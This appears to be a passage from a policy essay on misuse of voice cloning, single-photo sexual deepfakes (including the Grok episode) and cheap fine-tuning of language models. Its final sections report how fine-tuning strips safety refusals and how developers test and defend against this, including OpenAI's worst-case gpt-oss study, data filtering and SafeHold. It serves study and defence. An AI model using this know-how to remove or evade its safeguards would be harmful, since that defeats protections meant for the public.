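Azzuni and El Saddik set the limit for few-shot cloning at five minutes, partly because longer recordings are hard to obtain. This difficulty inconvenienced developers, but it also protected people who had never agreed to have their voices cloned.

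The need for several hours of audio always protected some people less than others. Politicians, actors and podcasters have that much speech online, so the requirement stopped protecting them once systems could learn from ordinary recordings. Tang and Groh cloned the voices of 100 public figures from YouTube interviews and podcasts, with approval from an ethics board. People close to the target may also have plenty of recordings. Sharma and colleagues mention a high school athletic director who used a cloned voice to fabricate racist statements by the school's principal.

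Agreeing to be recorded also doesn't mean consenting to every later use of the recording. A voice actor who agreed to read an audiobook in 2010 did not consent to a clone of their voice reading whatever a stranger might type in 2026. Sharma and colleagues point out that early speech datasets drew on hundreds of contributors, whose recordings now expose people to risks that hardly anyone foresaw.

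The change therefore matters most for private people whom strangers target. They used to be relatively safe because they had published little audio, but a single holiday video may now be enough to clone a voice. Private people far outnumber celebrities, and they have fewer ways to get a fake removed or to warn everyone who might hear it.

### Who needs the clip to be short

Cloning a voice from a short sample is most valuable to people who can no longer record a long one. Lavan and colleagues note that people who have lost their speech can use a device with a clone of their own voice. Apple's Personal Voice can help those who know they may lose their speech and have time to record themselves. But after a sudden illness, there may be only a few voicemails or home videos, which is too little for a system that needs several hours of audio. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, it described doctors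 who had recreated the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a video she had recorded for a school project.

Most other legitimate users could record more than a few seconds. An author who wants a clone to narrate an audiobook can speak for five minutes and will get a closer likeness. Reducing the requirement from hours to minutes helps such people a great deal, but reducing it further to seconds mostly saves them a little time. Unless many people have lost their voices and kept only a short recording, this last step is the least favourable under the break-even rule, because it mainly lets in scammers who have only a short clip.

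Speakers of languages with little data also benefit, though mainly because developers can train systems with fewer real recordings. Turkish has over 80 million speakers, but good recordings are scarce. Saygili and colleagues collected 9,216 hours of supposedly Turkish audio from YouTube and kept only 1,772 hours after filtering, so they used a larger multilingual model to generate another 16,423 hours of speech. Their system misread 1.44 percent of words on a public test, compared with 5.99 percent for their company's previous system.

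This improvement didn't require cloning a real person without permission. Alania-2's two built-in voices are artificial, and the company has also released a much smaller model with a single voice and no cloning feature. The smaller model misread only 1.05 percent of words on the same test, though it sounded less natural. Developers can therefore give speakers of a neglected language a clear reading voice without giving everyone a cloning tool. A Turkish speaker who has lost their voice still needs cloning, ideally from a recording in Turkish, because Alania-2 was much worse at producing Turkish from English recordings, with a similarity of 0.41.

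### Deliberate consent checks

Companies can replace the old practical barrier by asking for proof of the speaker's consent. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) found that four of the six products it examined (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) had no technical means of confirming consent. Users only had to tick a box stating that they had the right to clone the voice, and the researchers easily made clones from publicly available audio.

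The other two companies did more. According to NBC Miami, Resemble AI required a real-time recording, but the researchers easily got around this. Descript required the speaker to read a specific consent statement, which was somewhat effective. The test measured how easily people could misuse the products, not how often they did. The companies may have changed their products since. In July 2026, however, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) alleged in a legal complaint that Speechify still relied on little more than the user's own statement.

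A ticked box may discourage some honest but careless users, and it gives a company grounds for closing an account, but it does little against a fraudster who already plans to lie. Biometric Update reported that ElevenLabs has other measures, including customer screening and a system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. Blocking these voices helps against political fakes and fraudulent celebrity endorsements. It doesn't help private people, who lost the most protection when cloning began to need less audio.

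Alania-2 has a much stronger check for its professional clones. The speaker must read a randomly chosen Turkish sentence aloud within 15 minutes. The system then checks the words and compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. In a test with 13 people, Saygili and colleagues chose a threshold that rejected 0.5 percent of genuine readings and accepted 0.45 percent of impostors. The rejection figure is only approximate, because it is based on 84 pairs of recordings and a single rejection would be 1.2 percent.

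If these rates held in practice, the check would stop over 99 percent of impostors and wrongly reject about one in 200 legitimate users. It would score about 200 on Anderljung and Hazell's measure of how well a restriction is targeted, compared with 18 for the hypothetical identity check in the previous section. But everyone in the test could speak. People who have lost their speech cannot read a new sentence aloud, so the check excludes those with the strongest reason to want a clone. A company would need another way to approve them, perhaps through a hospital or speech therapist.

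The check also doesn't cover instant clones. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that the user's statement of consent is the only safeguard against misuse of these, though they plan to add live verification. They require the strict check for professional clones because these reproduce a voice more closely. That is understandable, but a stranger is much more likely to have three seconds of somebody's speech than several minutes, so protection is weakest where the audio is easiest to take without permission.

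Even a strict check only protects people from users of the service that applies it. NBC Miami notes that Descript's consent statement is difficult to fake except with a clone from another service, so one careless company can weaken the checks of the others. Open-weight models are even harder to control. PatientDesk AI keeps the weights of Alania-2 private, but the cloning model ZONOS3-Mini can run on a laptop, where no company can require a live reading.

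Families can also stop treating a voice as proof of identity. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor whom Arshad interviewed, recommends agreeing on a code word. This costs nothing and stays just as useful as clones improve. But each family has to do it before a scam call comes, and whoever answers has to remember to ask for the word while panicking.

### Reported losses

The FBI published separate figures on AI-related scams for the first time in April 2026, in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). Of about one million complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 22,364 mentioned AI.

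| Complaints | Reported losses | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | 100% |
| All that mention AI | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment scams that mention AI | $632 million | 3.0% |
| Business email scams that mention AI | $30 million | 0.14% |
| Distress scams | just over $5 million | 0.02% |

In a distress scam, the caller pretends to be a loved one in trouble or to be holding one captive. The FBI says these scams use cloned voices, though it doesn't confirm that every reported case did. Victims reported losing about $1 to distress scams for every $4,000 they lost to all the crimes in the FBI's report. On this evidence, the best-known misuse of short voice samples accounts for a tiny part of online crime.

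The total for voice cloning is probably higher, because cloned voices also appear in other categories. Criminals can use them to request payments from businesses or to make celebrities seem to endorse an investment. But celebrities and many executives already have plenty of speech online, so the drop from hours to seconds of required audio matters less for imitating them. The $632 million in investment losses also includes scams in which AI only wrote the messages. Easier voice cloning therefore accounts for only part of the $893 million.

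Arshad recounts a single case in which a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. That is about five times the total losses from distress scams reported to the FBI in 2025.

Many victims never complain to the authorities. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) gives a much higher total than the FBI, based on a survey of over 5,100 adults. ConsumerAffairs reports that many victims doubted they would get their money back or didn't know where to report the crime. If distress scams are under-reported to the same extent as scams in general, the true loss would be about $16 million. The true loss would have to be about 40 times the reported amount to reach even 1 percent of the FBI's total. This is possible, since people may be ashamed of having been fooled, but it would require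 under-reporting to be much worse for distress scams than for other crimes.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes a calculation by the Consumer Federation of America that puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are each about seven times the corresponding FBI figure, so the $6.3 billion estimate adds no separate evidence about AI.

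The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, so its count misses victims who never suspected a clone and may include some who mistook an accomplice crying on the phone for AI. In the Gallup survey, Arshad reports, 12 percent of scams involved AI or a deepfake, compared with about 2 percent of the FBI's complaints. Both figures depend on what victims noticed, and they are not directly comparable because the FBI's complaints also include crimes other than scams.

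The figures also don't show how much victims would have lost without voice cloning. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) points out that criminals were impersonating grandchildren long before they could clone their voices. Measuring the marginal risk, meaning the loss that cloning adds, would require data on failed attempts, and people rarely report calls that didn't fool them.

People aged 60 and over reported losing $584 million to the FBI's category of distress and romance scams in 2025, up 50 percent from $389 million in 2024. Their losses from all reported crimes rose by 59 percent, so losses in this category grew more slowly than the total. But the category combines distress scams with romance scams, which could easily hide a rise in distress scams, and the FBI did not record AI as a separate descriptor in earlier years.

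## Fake images of real people from a few photographs

Photographs of private people are easier to find than recordings of their voices, because friends, schools and employers also publish them. Faking a picture of someone used to take many photographs and now takes one. Cloned voices do most of their harm by deceiving people, but the best-documented abuse of faked pictures is sexual. People make fake intimate images of a classmate, a colleague or a celebrity without her consent, and these can hurt her even if nobody believes they are real.

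### Why one photograph is enough

Developers typically build an image generator by adding random noise to a huge collection of captioned pictures and training a model to remove it. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a new picture that fits a written description. It has already learned from pictures of a great many people how faces turn, wrinkle and catch the light, so fine-tuning it on one person only has to add what distinguishes that person's face.

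The result fits in a small add-on file because of a technique called low-rank adaptation. A model's parameters are stored in large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry, so a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns needs a million corrections. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original table unchanged and multiplies a column of 1,000 numbers by a row of 1,000 numbers, which produces all million corrections from only 2,000 numbers. In practice, it adds up the products of several such pairs. Most possible changes don't fit this form, but adding one face to a model that already draws faces is a small change. Training so few numbers also takes less memory and time.

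*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that someone can make an add-on with as few as 20 pictures, in as little as 15 minutes, on a home computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. These figures come from online tutorials and uploaders' descriptions. Some of the most popular add-ons used about 200 pictures.

Newer tools need no training on the target. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) found in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that people now make sexual images and videos from a single photograph. The tools take the photograph and a written request as input, and their developers have already trained them to change part of a picture while keeping the rest. The face comes from the photograph each time, much as a zero-shot voice cloner takes the voice from a clip. Altering a picture is easier than generating one from scratch because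 the face is already there at the right angle and in the right light.

### Thousands of ready-made likenesses

To find out how many models of particular people the public could download, Hawkins and colleagues collected the descriptions of every model variant that uploaders had labelled "celebrity" on one large hosting site. They did not generate any images. By the end of 2024, there were 34,439 such variants, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Four fifths were labelled as using low-rank adaptation.

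Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded these variants, and one of them had uploaded 975. The variants averaged over 5,000 downloads per uploader. People who downloaded a variant didn't have to collect the photographs or learn to train a model, because an uploader had already done both.

In a second part of the study, the researchers examined 15,349 variants of two popular families of open-weight image models on two sites, excluding those that hardly anyone used. They judged from names and descriptions that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96 percent of these variants depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent.

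The number of variants meant for sexual images is harder to determine. Uploaders labelled 14.5 percent of the "celebrity" variants "sexy" and 0.2 percent "nude", but the site forbade suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid these labels. Download counts also don't show how many images people made with a variant, or what kind.

Add-on files mostly threaten people with many published photographs, although one woman in the study had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Tools that need only one photograph put nearly everyone at risk. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual fakes posted on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026, and 56 percent depicted people who weren't celebrities. They compare this with 4.7 percent in earlier research, but the comparison exaggerates the change because that research covered a site that only allowed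 celebrities.

Comparisons within the board are more informative. Non-celebrities made up 60 percent of the people in videos, which users can make from one photograph, and 53 percent of the people in still images. The image model with the most add-on files produced 36 percent of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18 percent of those of non-celebrities. Both differences are consistent with private people becoming targets once users no longer needed to collect a set of pictures. The first difference is uncertain because it is small and the software that told celebrities from non-celebrities was right only 88 percent of the time in a test.

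Many users of the board still lacked the skill to make a fake themselves, so they posted a photograph and asked a small group of skilled users to do it. Elsewhere, skill was already no longer a barrier.

### What happened with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, where users can call on it in public conversations. In December 2025 xAI added image editing. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that an abuser previously had to find a tool, supply a photograph, make the fake in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, an abuser could do all of this with one short public reply to a woman's photograph.

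Use of the feature rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million, or 41 percent, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the number of sexualised images at about three million, including 23,000 of children, using a broader definition that covered men, children and anyone in swimwear. The estimate for children rests on 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

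Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites a separate count by a researcher who found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, similar in scale to the average of 200,000 that Conger and colleagues estimated. For comparison, they note that MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

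X narrowed access in two steps. On 8 January it limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later it blocked all users, including paying ones, from editing real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of sampled images from the end of December, before the first step, and in fewer than a tenth of those from 13 and 14 January, after it.

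Most of this drop had therefore happened before X announced the second step. The payment requirement may have deterred people who acted on a whim, as the helmet fines deterred motorcycle thieves. But X may also have added filters before announcing them, and the trend may have been fading anyway. Neither step covered Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that users could still make far more explicit images.

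The best later figures come from Fontana and colleagues, who collected two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. Among the conversations they could analyse, Grok produced an image in about 50,000. In 1,526 of these, or 3 percent, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one.

| Period | Counted by | Share of Grok's public image output |
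|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics | About 50% showed people in minimal clothing |
| 1 to 7 January | Conger and colleagues | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| 13 to 14 January | AI Forensics | Under 10% showed people in minimal clothing |
| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | 3% met an explicit request to sexualise a real person |

Only the two AI Forensics figures are directly comparable. Fontana and colleagues used a much stricter definition and had no data from before the limits, so their 3 percent shows that the abuse continued but not how much the limits reduced it. A fifth of the cases came from nine accounts, which suggests that banning persistent offenders would help. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) carried a report that such images were still on Grok.

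### How much of the new use is abuse

Putting a real person into an image has many legitimate uses. A film studio may want to make an actor look younger, an advertiser may want to show a model in ten different coats, and many people want a flattering portrait of themselves. As with voices, most legitimate users can easily supply more than the minimum number of pictures, so lowering it from 20 to one helps only a few of them, such as someone who wants a new portrait of a grandparent and has a single old photograph. Removing the training step helps many more, since hardly anybody would fine-tune a model to try out a haircut.

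An abuser, by contrast, often has only what the target has published, and so benefits from both changes. Misuse may therefore make up an unusually large part of the new use. Grok posted about 4.1 million more images in the nine days after Musk's post than in the nine days before. Roughly 36 to 44 percent of the additional images were sexualised, with the lower figure applying if all of the earlier images were sexualised and the higher if none were.

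The break-even rule can be applied to images as well as to people. These figures imply between 1.3 and 1.7 other new images for each sexualised one, so the burst did net harm if the average sexualised image did more than 1.7 times as much harm as the average other image did good. Most of the other images presumably provided a moment's amusement. The estimate is rough because Conger and colleagues' method detected sexual content but could not detect lack of consent, and some women may have asked for pictures of themselves. This was probably rare, since users presented themselves as the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed.

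Excluding those 57 cases leaves 1,469 that were probably abusive, or one for every 33 other image conversations. Even after X's limits, the total harm would outweigh the total benefit if a sexualised image did more than 33 times as much harm as an ordinary one did good. That is still a low threshold when the ordinary image is a joke and the sexualised one publicly humiliates someone.

The share of abuse is lower if one counts all uses of image generators. In the Oxford study, identifiable people were the subject of 7 percent of variants in the older model family and 29 percent in the newer one. The rest served other purposes, such as imitating an artistic style. Neither Hawkins and colleagues nor Fontana and colleagues measured how many people make portraits of themselves, so the balance between legitimate and malicious use of likenesses remains unknown.

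Safeguards can single out abusive use more easily for fake images than for cloned voices. Film studios and advertisers can prove consent, as some voice-cloning companies require, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosting sites demand such proof. That requirement would obstruct satirists, who rarely ask politicians for permission, but a block on sexual images of real people without their consent would barely affect satirists or studios. Such a block is highly targeted in Anderljung and Hazell's terms, at least if it works. Fontana and colleagues found that many abusive requests were for edits to clothing or pose that look harmless on their own, so a filter has to consider the photograph, the conversation and the result together.

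### What defenders gain

For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) asked 43 online safety specialists how generative AI was changing their work. Between March 2024 and January 2025, they held five day-long workshops on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. Most of the researchers work for Google, which hosted the workshops, and the participants knew this.

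The specialists expected AI to help as well. It could flag abusive material in languages for which a platform has no human moderators, and spare moderators from looking at the worst of it. It could group photographs of the same child for investigators, or guide a victim through the reporting forms of several platforms. But they described most of these benefits as possibilities, while the problems were already happening. One child-safety specialist said that workloads sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated.

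For years, the same few hundred thousand known child abuse images circulated, and platforms could recognise them by comparing each upload with a shared list of digital fingerprints. A newly generated image isn't on any list, and an abuser can make as many as they like. Defenders need software that recognises abuse in new images, but some commercial models restrict anything involving children so tightly that child-safety workers can't use them to build it. Abusers can use open-weight models that don't have these restrictions.

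Even a perfect detector of fakes would leave much of the harm in place. A parent who learns that a caller's voice is synthetic can avoid losing money to a scam, but a woman shown in a fake picture already knows it is fake. On X, the request to Grok often appeared directly above the image, so nobody needed software to tell where the image came from. Conger and colleagues quote a post in which one woman wrote, "Immediately delete this." Victims of intimate-image abuse, whether the images are real or fake, describe isolation and ruptured relationships, according to interviews with 75 people that Fontana and colleagues cite.

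Detection can still help a woman whose employer believes the picture, or weaken a blackmailer's threat. Otherwise it helps only if a platform uses it to stop the image before anyone sees it, or to remove it quickly. Platforms don't always remove images quickly, even when victims report them. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers reported intimate images to X. Over three weeks, X removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity, but promptly removed those reported as copyright violations.

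### Laws against the image and laws against the tool

The main American law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them promptly when notified. Britain's Online Safety Act also puts duties on platforms. In September 2026 its regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes.

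The early evidence on the American law is discouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three forums before and after the House of Representatives passed the bill at the end of April 2025 and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. It used other pornographic sections of the same forums to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without these events. Activity rose above that estimate on all three forums. On one, the deepfake section received about 737 more posts a week than expected.

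This doesn't mean that the law increased the abuse. The three forums could have grown by taking in users of the closed site, even if the total had shrunk. On the forum with the 737 extra posts, the rise also began before the House vote. The data end in September 2025, and platforms didn't have to have removal procedures in place until May 2026, so the study is better evidence that the prospect of punishment didn't deter people than that removal doesn't work.

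Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover (Faisal (2026), *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Providers of general-purpose systems must also have adequate technical safeguards against such images before they can offer those systems in the EU (Kitson (2026), *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

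A ban on the tool can prevent an image from being made, while detection can't undo the harm once the image exists. It is too early to measure the ban's effect, but NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites still accessible when it began. Enforcing the ban may be harder than passing it. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) doubts that new rules are the best response when regulators haven't vigorously enforced the old ones. The EU opened an investigation of X over Grok under an existing law in early 2026, and the case was still undecided in December. X had filed three annual risk reports under that law without mentioning Grok.

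A ban is harder to enforce against open-weight models. Cui and colleagues traced sexual model variants that forum users shared through an archive. The original hosts had deleted 63 percent of the variants at least once, but every deleted variant was still available to download. A ban can therefore have the most effect on hosted services, because they have an owner to fine and people without technical skill depend on them.

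## Fine-tuning language models with few examples

Developers adapt language models by training a general model a little further on a small set of examples, much as people do to make an image generator produce a particular face. A hospital can do this to make a chatbot write discharge letters in the hospital's format. Someone else can do it to make the same chatbot stop refusing dangerous requests, which usually takes much less data.

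### Why fine-tuning has become cheap

Most of a fine-tuned model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so the user needs much less data, as Hernandez and colleagues found for Python code. Low-rank adaptation, the technique behind the image add-ons, also works for text. It reduces the computing needed because it trains only a small set of numbers added to the model.

In a fairly large fine-tuning job, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text. This took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour per processor. Pretraining the same models had taken 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many.

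Many fine-tuning jobs are much smaller. *DataShield* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on 10,000 examples of everyday instructions and answers. At 300 tokens each, these would total 3 million tokens and cost about a dollar to process on the same assumptions. The main expense is then collecting good examples and checking the result.

The largest open-weight models are an exception. Running and fine-tuning them still takes substantial compute and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework also lists what legitimate users gain from models they can alter. They can adapt a model to a language or profession that its developer neglected, and keep sensitive data on their own premises. Security teams can adapt one to look for flaws in their own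 systems.

### Removing a refusal and adding a skill

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after pretraining, when it already has most of its knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the view that this training puts a behavioural "wrapper" around the model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. On this view, someone who wants to undo the training only has to change the model's behaviour, not teach it new abilities. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers found in 2024 that fine-tuning on 100 examples could make a safety-trained model comply with over 70 percent of harmful test requests.

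Fine-tuning on harmful data can stop a model from refusing harmful requests without removing its ability to recognise them. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models on harmful data, after which each complied with more than 96 percent of the harmful requests in one test. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Given one of each, it identified the harmful one more than 97 percent of the time, about as well as before the fine-tuning.

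Teaching a model a subject it hasn't learned takes far more data. At 300 tokens each, 100 examples contain 30,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 10,000 times as much text to try to teach models a field of biology missing from their pretraining, and the models still resisted learning it. The comparison is loose because one experiment measured willingness to answer and the other measured knowledge.

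Easier fine-tuning therefore helps some users more than others. A translator who wants a chatbot to work in a language with few written sources has to supply text in that language, while a misuser who wants something the model already knows only has to remove a refusal. Most misusers don't need any training data, because they can download a model that someone else has already fine-tuned not to refuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

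However, removing a model's refusals only gives malicious users access to capabilities the model already has. They gain little if it can't help with a dangerous task.

Legitimate users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Reddy and colleagues note that this happens with popular instruction datasets in which no example looks harmful. In their own analysis, the examples most associated with unsafe behaviour included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools. The damage also depends on the model. According to *DataShield*, one popular dataset caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen2.5. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customer letters therefore has to retest the chatbot's safety, even if the original developer tested it thoroughly.

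### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could collect specialist data but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

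A limited amount of extra training cut the model's refusal rate to nearly 0 percent without reducing its general ability. The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology, where they gave it a web browser, and in hacking, where they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

The fine-tuned model's biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. OpenAI compared it with o3, a hosted model that it had judged to be below its threshold for "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model already available to download.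 It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The extra training made almost no difference to the model's hacking performance. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, no model completed any task without hints from the researchers. The fine-tuned model often managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. Training on 264 hacking challenges did little to correct these general weaknesses.

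The study thus also supports the asymmetry, since even OpenAI's own training methods added little hacking skill. But gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to solve problems, so a model with less of that training might have gained more.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, and OpenAI went on to release gpt-oss.

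The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't give its competitors' models the same malicious training. But the study may understate what a determined adversary could achieve. It used a fairly small training dataset, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might do better by training the model on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, even if no single model adds much to what people can already download. Their results apply to a model from 2025, and they expected that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at the same pace.

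Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues, whose review covers research up to about the end of 2025, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Tse and colleagues now call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. They describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely as a hosted service, and finally as downloadable weights after Z.AI had completed its safety evaluations.

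### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the harmful knowledge, a developer can try to keep that knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this with a two-stage filter for biology that could be relevant to weapons. The first stage searches each pretraining document for terms on a list and passes about 92 percent of documents, which contain too few of the terms to be flagged. A small AI classifier then reads the flagged documents and removes those that look dangerous. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document. Running the two-stage filter took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the model.

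The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that kept them from comparing the answer options. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the filtered-out subject, more than ten times as many as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid a competing defence added after pretraining. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

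Filtering makes tampering harder, but the computing is still inexpensive. The fine-tuning that the models resisted would cost about $100 at the assumed rental price. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps might cost only tens of dollars, and they say it is unclear whether obtaining the training data would be a serious obstacle. If filtering does keep misusers out, the main obstacle is probably data. A misuser would need a large specialist collection instead of a hundred examples, and might need some expertise to assemble it.

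More precise filters can have a stronger effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, needed 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. Filtering whole documents increased the computing needed only about 30 times. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger.

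In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Bringing a billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

Filtering can also hurt legitimate users. In the medical experiments, Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, and they answered common health questions correctly only about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model. Their scores in biology and other subjects didn't noticeably fall. Filtering takes the knowledge away from doctors and misusers alike. If dangerous biology were filtered out, vaccine researchers would be among those who lose the most.

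A provider can restore some of the filtered-out knowledge to a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the missing subject when given the relevant text. They suggest that a provider could connect such a model to a restricted library for trusted users only. With an open-weight model, the same ability is a weakness, because anyone can supply the text. Adding another defence helped, but none of the models they tested withstood supplied text combined with further fine-tuning. They point out that a model probably gives little uplift to a misuser who has already found the right document and could read it. That seems less reassuring for a novice who can't understand the document without help.

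Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce lasting ignorance of a whole scientific field, but not of a narrow topic within one, and that it doesn't reliably prevent simple behaviours such as insulting people. They are unsure how well it works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results also depend on how the filtering is done. OpenAI removed harmful material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model without that reduction.

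Image models are harder to protect by filtering their training data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that an image model still produced unsafe pictures in 16.6 percent of tests after the researchers had removed all the unsafe pictures they could identify. Fine-tuning it on safe pictures alone raised the figure to 25.3 percent. A model can probably combine ordinary things it has seen into an unsafe picture, whereas it can't easily deduce an obscure laboratory result.

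### Making refusals harder to remove

Other defences leave the knowledge in the model and try to protect its refusals. Some aim to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective, while others aim to make it ruin the model's general abilities, so that the resulting model is willing to help a misuser but useless. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these defences on four open-weight models at three training speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some runs made a model harmful only by damaging its other abilities.

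The developer of an open-weight model is at a disadvantage because it has to choose its defence before release, while a misuser can decide afterwards how long to keep training. Stronger protection can also make the model worse for legitimate users. Casper and colleagues report that when a defence survives repeated fine-tuning, the model often loses general knowledge and fluency.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service is in a better position, because customers supply the data but the company runs the training. Tian and colleagues designed SafeHold for this case. At each training step, the provider also trains the model on eight safety examples of its own. These keep the start of the model's answers close to the original model's and teach it to carry a refusal through to the end. The second part matters because a model that begins to refuse may still comply. In one test, the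 fine-tuned model produced harmful content for 22 of 32 harmful requests that it had seemed over 90 percent likely to begin by refusing.

SafeHold reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 72 percentage points on average compared with unprotected fine-tuning. The protected models also scored 10 points higher on a coding test and refused only 2.7 percent of harmless requests. These figures come from models fine-tuned on harmful data, so they don't show how much the defence would interfere with an honest customer's task.

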